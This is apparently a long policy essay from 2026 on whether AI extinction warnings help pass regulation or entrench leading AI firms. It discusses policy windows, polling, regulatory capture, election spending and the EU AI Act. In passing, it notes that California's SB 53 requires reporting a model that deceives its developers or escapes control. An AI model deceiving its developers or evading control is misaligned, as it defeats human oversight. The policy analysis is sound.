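- The politics stream consists of the public mood, lobbying and changes in who holds office.

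DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy window as a brief opportunity to join the three streams. Someone has to join them, such as a senator or campaigner who keeps a draft ready. Some windows open on schedule, as when a new parliament meets, and others with a crisis. The Commons Social Change Library lists several reasons they close, including the crisis passing, a key official leaving or no single proposal winning enough support.

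A dramatic warning can turn a remote possibility into a public problem and change the political mood within days, but it doesn't produce a bill. Kingdon's model therefore implies that a warning mainly helps proposals that already exist. After the extinction statement of May 2023, legislators had almost no statutes on extreme risk to copy. By September 2026 they had California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both cover frontier models.

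The same reasoning suggests that a warning may do little for some present-day harms. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applied Kingdon's model to 63 strategic documents on AI that the American government published between 2016 and 2020. The documents discussed ethics a great deal in general terms, but often without making specific proposals. Privacy did better in this respect than fairness or inequality, possibly because officials believed engineers could fix privacy problems. If fairness rules were held back by the lack of a proposal that officials considered workable, more attention to AI would not have supplied one.

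### Salience and coalition

A warning could raise an issue's salience, the importance people give it compared with others, and so win time on the political agenda for a measure such as compulsory safety testing before release. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime" a week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

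Campaigners can't rely on any particular warning to open the way to regulation. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at frontier laboratories since 2023. The earlier ones had far less effect, and one difference was Evan Hubinger's public support.

The second mechanism is coalition-building, in which talk of extinction attracts politicians who are unmoved by arguments about bias. In September 2025, for example, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems. The department runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, which makes the tests look more like national security and less like a new bureaucracy. But Hawley may have had other reasons for sponsoring the bill. *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026)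 described him as preparing to run for president as a critic of technology companies.

Rules on ordinary harms did not always need extinction talk to pass. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied four laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022, on matters including facial recognition, discrimination in insurance and automated job interviews, and found that the parties often compromised. Sponsors often placed a bill in a policy area where the parties weren't already fighting, which they call "subsystem shopping", and called academics as witnesses. A computer science professor played a key role in Idaho's debate over software that scores defendants before trial.

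Jacobson and colleagues chose laws that had passed, so their cases can't show how many similar bills failed for lack of Republican votes. Most of the 19 AI laws that states enacted in those years promoted innovation, commissioned studies or built up state expertise, and imposed no new rules. Extinction talk may therefore have been more useful for passing strict rules than mild ones.

### How far the tools reach ordinary harms

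Spillover occurs when a tool that legislators justify by the risk of catastrophe also helps address ordinary harms. The usual candidates are incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a public testing body.

SB 53 requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk. They must also report deaths or injuries that result from someone stealing or altering a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or from losing control of a model, even if there is only one victim. A model that deceives its developers in ways that make catastrophe more likely must be reported too. The law's definition of an incident does not cover ordinary scams, sexual deepfakes or biased rejections.

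A broader definition could cover a chatbot's harm to its user, but discrimination is harder to report. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants. The employer can make that comparison, but the company that built the model usually can't. Even a well-drafted reporting duty on developers would therefore miss much discrimination.

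Whistleblower protection depends on which disclosures a law covers. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act itself. Someone worried about a companion chatbot's effect on children might have to rely on other laws. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, is broader. It would cover reports of any violation of federal law connected with AI, including illegal racial discrimination by hiring software.

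A public testing body's resources are the easiest to adapt to other harms. Inspectors who check whether a model helps with hacking could also test it for bias by giving it identical CVs under different names and comparing its ratings. Whether they do is a political decision. Britain's institute said in 2025 that it would not focus on bias, although it took on criminal uses of AI. Testing before release also can't show how an employer will later use a model.

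Spillover is thus most plausible for hacking, fraud and sudden harm to users, and least plausible for discrimination, which is central to the critics' case.

Concern about present harms could also help regulators address catastrophic risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that anger about chatbots and teenage suicides could lead to safety testing, audits, liability and whistleblower protection, which officials could then use against those risks. They don't test this, and they concede that campaigns about such harms may produce only age limits on chatbots. But if they are right, a testing body or a reporting duty is not by itself evidence that extinction talk was needed to create it.

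### What moves legislators

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* describes a field experiment that Schiff and Schiff ran on US state legislators in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT. Some legislators received a message built around a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. Others received neutral, factual information with fact sheets. A comparison group received only basic information about the civil society organisation behind the messages.

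The researchers recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar, or attended it. Stories produced a relative increase in engagement of 30 per cent over the comparison group, and expert information did about as well. For example, if 10 in 100 legislators responded to the basic message, 13 in 100 would respond to a story.

The result supports one step of the enabling claim, that a story can win a legislator's attention at least as well as expertise can. It doesn't show that an extinction narrative would do the same. One of the stories was a race narrative and the other was about a present-day harm, so campaigners against biased software could cite the experiment just as fairly. Interest in a webinar also takes little commitment, and a legislator who clicks on a story about extinction out of curiosity may still vote against a costly rule.

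### What moves the public

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction, but argue that saying so has not produced lasting public pressure for rules. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

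This method forces a choice, unlike the rating scales in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Messages about jobs did best overall. Those about children also did well and had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

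The ranking shows which messages people preferred, not how many people would act on them. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message that ranks last with the public might still be the one that persuades a committee chair.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the score is low because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations on AI messages. They also use Google search data, which they call illustrative but limited. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023 at a very low level. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine,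 a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT.

People who hear the argument at length may react differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, at a talk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. But an audience that chose to attend and began with a median estimate of 50 per cent is unlike the general public.

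Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that an account of a real incident can make the danger believable. The firm tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Its first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second replaced them with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

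The groups were small, and the firm also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. A result from the first round also complicates the enabling claim, because participants supported six proposed measures, including government testing and incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### Polling after September 2026

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) provides a baseline from before Coxon's warning. It reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent ranked AI among their top two issues.

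After the warning, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The gap between 27 and 73 per cent doesn't measure the effect of the warning, because a person can be concerned about something without thinking it likely. The poll also found that 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had barely changed since March.

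In the same poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, so demand for one kind of rule had not displaced demand for the other.

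AI still didn't decide many votes in November. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in late October. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) cites a Republican firm's post-election poll in which AI came last among the issues behind people's votes, at 1 per cent. Yet opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Those contests were about buildings near people's homes, which fits the finding that nearer harms mobilise people better.

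Leicht thinks such polls understate AI's importance, because voters who are angry about AI may report their concern as one about jobs, inequality or the environment. That is plausible, but it only partly supports the claim that extinction talk opens the way to regulation, since a voter who is angry about AI's effect on jobs will not necessarily press for rules on rogue models. Because support for such rules is broad but few voters treat the issue as a priority, a legislator can safely vote for them or ignore them.

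### Closed windows

Critics of the claim that extinction talk opens the way to regulation can cite what happened in Congress after 2023. On 16 May that year, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee discussed licences, audits and new federal agencies for AI, but no federal licensing law had followed by mid-2025. By then, attention in Congress had shifted towards AI's benefits and a dispute over state laws, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025).

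Supporters can reply that a proposal may survive after its political window closes. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 and signed SB 53, a milder successor, the next year. Leicht expected another window to open soon after the new Congress takes office in January 2027 and to close as the presidential primaries approach later that year. During that window, legislators would want to pass something on AI, whether or not it was any good.

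In that situation, Leicht argues, a separate section on frontier models would be easy to drop during negotiations, so the better plan is to build it into a measure that voters already want. A child safety law, for instance, could require tests for deception and flattery instead of only checking users' ages. This would be deliberate spillover, with concern about a present-day harm helping to pass a rule on frontier models. The plan is also risky, because the same negotiations could end with Congress overriding state laws in return for narrow federal protections.

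### Backlash and lost credibility

A warning can also turn people against the cause. Axios reports that some people called Hubinger's support for Coxon "fear marketing" because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A warning from inside the industry may therefore sound like an advertisement or a plea for favourable rules.

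Politicians may react as well. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. But this is weak evidence that the warnings of 2023 backfired, because there had been an election since and the race narrative gave the new administration a separate reason to oppose rules. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the growing divide between the parties to better-organised lobbying, stricter proposals and the spread of AI into subjects the parties already fought over. All of these could have arisen without talk of extinction.

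Opponents of regulation have gained little from a voter backlash so far. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political groups that wanted faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories in November 2026. Anger about data centres explains at least part of that result, so it doesn't prove that voters welcomed warnings about extinction.

A failed prediction damages credibility in a different way, because opponents can quote it for years. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics still bring up the episode. Coxon's prediction has a deadline, "by the end of the decade", so sceptics will be able to cite it too if it fails.

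The GPT-2 episode did not stop governments from listening to much graver warnings four years later, so the damage can be temporary. Withholding warnings can also do harm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites an argument that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers did the same, regulators would plan for a smaller danger than the researchers privately expected.

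ARCHES also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought that films about the end of the world made it harder to persuade the public of real catastrophes. But when Engagious's second script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, participants, who had just heard about a real break-in, mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* and still took the danger more seriously. Campaigners who rely on such incidents can lose credibility by exaggerating them, but they don't have to wait until the end of the decade for evidence that they were right.

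## The claim that extinction talk protects the largest companies

Critics who say that extinction talk entrenches the leading AI companies make the charge in three versions:

- Pretence: company leaders don't believe their own warnings, or exaggerate them, and use them to win favourable rules.
- Side effect: the leaders are sincere, but the rules that follow still weaken their smaller rivals.
- Indispensability: the warnings make the companies look like the only people who can handle the danger, so officials depend on them whatever the rules say.

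Private messages, share sales and lobbying records can help show whether a warning is a pretence, but not whether a rule harms competition as a side effect, which depends on what the rule costs and who pays. Companies could become indispensable to officials even in a country with no AI law, and the evidence for that would be whom officials consult, hire and believe. Proof that every executive was sincere would refute only the charge of pretence.

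### Why a company might welcome regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He listed what an industry might want from the state: subsidies, fixed prices, obstacles to substitute products, and control over who may enter the market. Requiring a licence to train frontier models would control who may enter the frontier AI market.

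Stigler explained an industry's success in shaping regulation by how gains and losses are spread. Suppose a rule moves $1 billion a year from 100 million customers to five companies. Each customer loses $10, which is hardly enough reason to write to a legislator, while each company gains $200 million and can afford a large lobbying team. In AI, however, the investors who back start-ups are also few and rich, so the theory doesn't predict which wealthy group will win.

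Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that scholars were too quick to diagnose capture. They wanted anyone alleging it to define the public interest, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended this and worked for it. By that standard, an unintended side effect isn't capture, however much it helps the largest companies. They also distinguished strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which a rule still does some good but less than it should. A weakly captured safety law would be worth amending rather than repealing. Carpenter also described "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens rules instead of using them to keep rivals out.

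*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how a company can profit from something that costs it money. Suppose a rule raises a leader's cost per customer by Δc but raises its rivals' costs by more, so that the market price rises by Δp. If the leader keeps its q customers, its profit changes by

(Δp − Δc)q.

A market leader with 10 million subscribers gains $20 million from a rule that costs it $1 per subscriber and lets it charge each one $3 more, even if no rival goes out of business. A fixed cost, such as an annual audit, helps the leader mainly by keeping new rivals out or driving existing ones out, because it doesn't make an extra subscriber more expensive to serve.

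Bruce Yandle, another economist, described the politics in 1983 as an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supply the moral argument and the bootleggers profit, without the two groups needing to meet.

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" analogy to AI in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI. His bootleggers were chief executives who stood to gain from a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source software. Andreessen expected the bootleggers to get what they wanted. He had money at stake too, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups that such rules could hurt. The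 analogy is also imperfect because Yandle's groups were separate people, whereas one AI executive can both fear the technology and profit from the rule. Showing that an executive would profit therefore doesn't prove that the fear is insincere.

### What a $5 million rule costs

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in auditors, lawyers and testing staff. That is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10 per cent for one that takes in $50 million, and may be more than the smaller company's profit. If legislators exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, the level at which the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 begin, the smaller company avoids this cost.

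| Annual revenue | Cost without exemption | Cost with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |

With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing and the leader pays in full, so the law slightly favours start-ups over leaders. The heaviest burden relative to revenue now falls on companies just above the $500 million threshold. A challenger with $1 billion in revenue spends 50 times as large a share of it as the leader does, and a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on $5 million in costs for $2 million in extra revenue. Companies of that size may be the ones most likely to threaten a leader, so an exemption reduces but does not remove the risk of entrenchment.

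Revenue is an imperfect measure of size in AI. A start-up may have no revenue but a billion dollars from investors and a model as powerful as the leader's. An exemption based on revenue would leave that model unregulated. A compute threshold would cover it, and the $5 million would then be 0.5 per cent of the start-up's funds. The type of burden also matters. A fine of 1 per cent of revenue takes the same share from every company, but a rule that delays releases hurts a company with one product more than a company with ten.

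European privacy law gives some evidence that regulation can help a leading company even when legislators aim to protect privacy. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising and measuring traffic. Just after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, websites used about 15 per cent fewer of these vendors, and the market became about 17 per cent more concentrated, with Google gaining relative to its rivals. The change had largely faded by the end of the year. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it has a similar effect.

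### What the companies asked for

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, with the power to withdraw licences. He added that the rules should not slow down smaller start-ups or open-source projects. Andreessen's essay about bootleggers appeared three weeks later.

OpenAI did not keep asking for licences, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". A company that wanted licences to shut out rivals would have had good reason to keep asking. A critic can reply that OpenAI risked nothing by asking in 2023, when no licensing law was close to passing, and that the request won Altman a friendly hearing. If so, the request gave OpenAI a reputation for responsibility but did not protect it from competitors.

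The companies' positions on actual bills are better evidence, because companies can work out how a bill's terms would affect them. The main examples were California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024; its milder successor, SB 53; and proposals in Congress in 2025 to block state AI laws.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Investors and start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 100 start-ups opposed |
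| SB 53 | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Endorsed | Andreessen Horowitz argued that many state AI bills risked being unconstitutional |
| Blocking state laws | Sought relief from state rules | Opposed | Andreessen Horowitz supported |

Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, supported it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few start-ups would have had to comply, but many feared losing the free models they build on.

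Most of the leading companies opposed SB 1047, which would have been against their own interest if they had expected the bill to protect them. Their opposition is strong evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole uses fear to obtain strict rules. It is weaker evidence against the idea that strict rules protect the largest companies as a side effect, because a company that thinks it can avoid regulation altogether may oppose even a rule that would hurt its rivals more. European companies of very different sizes also fought over the rules for general-purpose models.

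Anthropic is the obvious exception. It could gain from such laws even against rivals of its own size, because a law that requires developers to publish safety plans costs less for a company that already publishes them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei answered that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. That is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic was trying to crush start-ups, but it doesn't address challengers just above the threshold or the advantage of already publishing safety plans.

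### The money in the 2026 elections

In the 2026 midterms, AI companies and investors funded both sides of the argument about regulation, largely through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Leading the Future network wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, while the Public First network wants stronger safeguards.

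OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz have each given it $25 million. Anthropic gave Public First Action, a nonprofit in the opposing network, $20 million in February 2026 and promised another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026).

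Citation Needed, a project by the writer Molly White, counted $80.8 million raised by Leading the Future's network by the autumn. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Public First Action supplied its own figure, and the Leading the Future count leaves out a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, so the totals show only that the two sides had roughly similar funding.

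Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports a total of more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. This total combines donors who want opposite laws, so it is less useful for testing the claim that extinction talk entrenches the largest companies than for studying money in politics generally.

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not show where voters stood on the issue. Both networks grew cautious after the primaries. In late October, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending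 had gone to contested general election races. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future's affiliates spent the most in the general election on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost despite their $4.8 million.

Campaign money could also influence legislation beyond the elections it is spent on. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might drop a similar bill before anyone spent anything to oppose it. That would be corrosive capture, because the industry would have weakened rules based on fear of catastrophe instead of using them to its advantage.

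Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that some lawmakers call Anthropic's campaign for regulation a disguised power grab, and quotes the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis as saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Salop and Scheffman make the same point, but Earle names no provision that would hinder a competitor. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its money on elections, but that money can still free other donations for elections.

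### How officials come to depend on the companies

At the hearing where Altman proposed licences, Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations. The exchange mattered even without a rule favouring Altman's company, because a senator who wanted to control the company was asking its chief executive who should do it.

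For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence. Fifteen brought up agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence on academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Seven described cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's outlook because they respect or envy the people in it. The experts worried mainly that influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Only the last of these worries resembles the claim about extinction talk. The study reports what these experts believe about industry influence and doesn't measure how often it changed a rule.

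Emilio Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* examines how the companies make themselves look necessary. Barkett closely compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, of about 10,000, and found the same four moves in both:

- The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei calls it dangerous for company leaders to see themselves as prophets "leading their people to salvation", and goes on to predict the defeat of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.
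- The writer presents advanced AI as the next stage of history. Altman's sequence runs from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age", as though no investor had decided anything.
- The writer admits a risk and moves on. Altman concedes that the story won't be entirely positive, but says that the upside is "so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves to work out how to handle the risks.
- The writer makes the company central without advertising it. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and "we" can mean humanity in one sentence and the company in the next.

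Barkett calls the last move "implicit indispensability". Amodei's essay names Anthropic only twice, but it describes a future that somebody has to build, and readers know that Anthropic is building it. Barkett says that none of this is evidence of bad faith, so the paper supports the charge that the essay makes Anthropic seem indispensable, but has no bearing on whether Amodei is sincere.

The method makes the finding hard to refute, because it treats Amodei's near-silence about Anthropic as a subtle kind of self-promotion, and a critic would have called praise on every page self-promotion too. Barkett also had no comparison essay from a company in a different position, and acknowledges having no evidence of how readers reacted. Both essays are hopeful, so they show that a vision of paradise can make a company seem indispensable, but they don't establish that a warning of extinction does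 the same. Jacob Coxon's account of Anthropic suggests that it can, since he said that staff there justified racing ahead by arguing that no rival would behave as responsibly.

The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and large that it outranks everything else. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres by arguing that people were not going to solve climate change by themselves but AGI might. Anyone who accepts this has no reason to ask how much power a particular data centre uses, because any harm would be small compared with the benefit of solving climate change. The institute adds that such promises keep investment flowing into ever larger models, which favours the few companies that already control the chips and data.

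In the institute's view, talk of existential risk has much the same effect. It makes flawed systems look all-powerful, reinforces the idea of an arms race with China, and reduces the policy debate to whether AI should speed up or slow down. As a result, nurses who know how a hospital works and parents who object to face recognition in a classroom have less influence than people who can talk about AGI.

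This account of how a trump card works in an argument is persuasive, but there is weaker evidence that officials have played it. Schmidt was an outside witness. The institute's other main evidence is the support that both the Biden and Trump administrations gave to American AI companies, which fits the race narrative even without claims about extinction. The institute also relied on doubts about the technology, citing a survey in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey predates the systems of 2026. But the objection to trump cards would still hold if AGI arrived, because people living near a polluted river would still want to know who was responsible.

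Extinction warnings can also make officials less dependent on the companies if they lead governments to build public testing bodies. A testing body with its own staff and computers gives officials people to ask besides Altman and Amodei. If the warnings instead lead governments to sign voluntary agreements with the companies, they probably make officials more dependent.

### Are the warnings a pretence?

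*AGI Hype*, an essay on the industry's motives, argues that an AI company does best by steering officials towards AGI. If AGI never arrives, rules aimed at it leave companies free to profit from ordinary AI, without the restraints that rules on ordinary AI would impose. If AGI does arrive, nobody can say which rules would suit the industry.

The argument assumes that rules about AGI replace rules about ordinary AI (the crowding-out claim) and don't restrict products already on sale. But a licence for frontier models would restrict those products even if AGI never came. The essay also concedes that it is "impossible to present evidence" about the industry's intentions. That goes too far, since courts regularly infer intentions from emails, drafts and payments. But incentives alone can't show what a company intends, because an honest company would have the same ones.

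Coxon's resignation in September 2026 partly tests this claim. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. People usually believe a warning more readily when the speaker gives something up to make it, and Coxon gave up shares in a company about to go public.

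Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he would gain if his warning made the whole industry look more valuable. But he accused OpenAI of irresponsibility by name and said that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, which would be unlikely to raise its share price. This is evidence only about Coxon's sincerity, and Anthropic's executives could be insincere even if he is sincere.

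Evan Hubinger's support for Coxon is closer to evidence about the company than to advertising. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for the problem, an admission an advertisement would not normally include.

The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, made the charge of pretence without qualification and called the resignation an "op". It said Anthropic had fallen behind OpenAI and wanted regulators to eliminate its competitors. It pointed out that officers of three campaign groups had shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes, and that all three groups or their affiliates had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

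The quick reposts may mean that the campaigners knew about the resignation in advance, but they don't show that Anthropic did. Tallinn has funded work on existential risk for many years, and people who share a fear and a donor would probably promote the same post without instructions from a company. The Daily Wire also treated the employees' support for Coxon as a sign of the plot. But a believer could have called it a cover story if they had contradicted him, so their reaction can't count as evidence of a plot. The article itself raised the best objection: a company about to sell shares seems to hurt itself by announcing that its product might kill people.

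That objection isn't decisive either. Investors may hear "dangerous" as "powerful", and may expect to sell their shares long before any catastrophe. Several kinds of evidence would help to decide whether the warnings were marketing:

- Messages or payments that showed Anthropic planning Coxon's resignation, or helping to draft his post, would confirm the charge. A thorough search by a court or a congressional committee that found nothing would weaken it.
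- American law makes companies liable for misleading statements to investors. If executives told investors privately that the danger was negligible while telling the public that it was grave, the public warning would look false. A paragraph on extinction in a prospectus proves little by itself, because lawyers list every risk they can think of.
- If the warnings stopped once the shares had been sold, with no new evidence that AI had become safer, that would support the charge. Warnings that continued while the share price fell would count against it.
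- Support for rules that would cost Anthropic more than its rivals would be strong evidence of sincerity. Support that disappeared whenever a bill had real costs for the company would be evidence of the opposite.

After Coxon's warning, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, "given everything happening with safety", and Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Wimbish and Dayen suspect that the real reason may be financial, since OpenAI and Anthropic both spend money very quickly. They also object to Amodei's suggestion that governments let the biggest AI companies coordinate their pace, which they call "cartelization". Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree on how much to produce. Wimbish and Dayen cite reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up their own standards organisation.

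An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would save each of them some of the money it spends keeping up with the others, but it would also give their challengers time to catch up. The leaders would therefore gain lasting protection only if the agreement bound the challengers too, or if governments required companies to get approval from the leaders' standards organisation before selling AI. Legislators can check the text of any exemption from competition law for either provision, without knowing what Altman or Amodei believes.

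## The European Union: general-purpose models and high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act covers both hiring software and frontier models. The same institutions negotiated both sets of rules, often in the same meetings, so any trade-off between them should be easier to see here than in most places.

### Two kinds of rule in one law

Some of the Act's rules apply to particular uses of AI. It bans a few, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and classes others as high-risk. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants must look for and correct bias, keep documentation and make sure people can oversee the system.

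Other rules apply to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. A provider, meaning the company that puts a model on the market, must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models have only the copyright and training-data duties. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider has all four duties, even if the model is open-source, and must also test the model, including by attacking it, report serious incidents and protect the model against hackers.

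The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which puts the model in the stricter tier.

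The legal definition of systemic risk is broader than extinction and covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts the risks that the Act mentions into four categories, one of which is harmful bias and discrimination. The systemic-risk tier can also exclude a model that poses a catastrophic danger. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a protein-design model, could make biological weapons easier to develop, but apparently falls outside the tier because of how the Act and the Commission's guidelines define a general-purpose model.

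### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified systems by their intended purpose, as European product law often does, but a language model has no single purpose. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared regulating one this way to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

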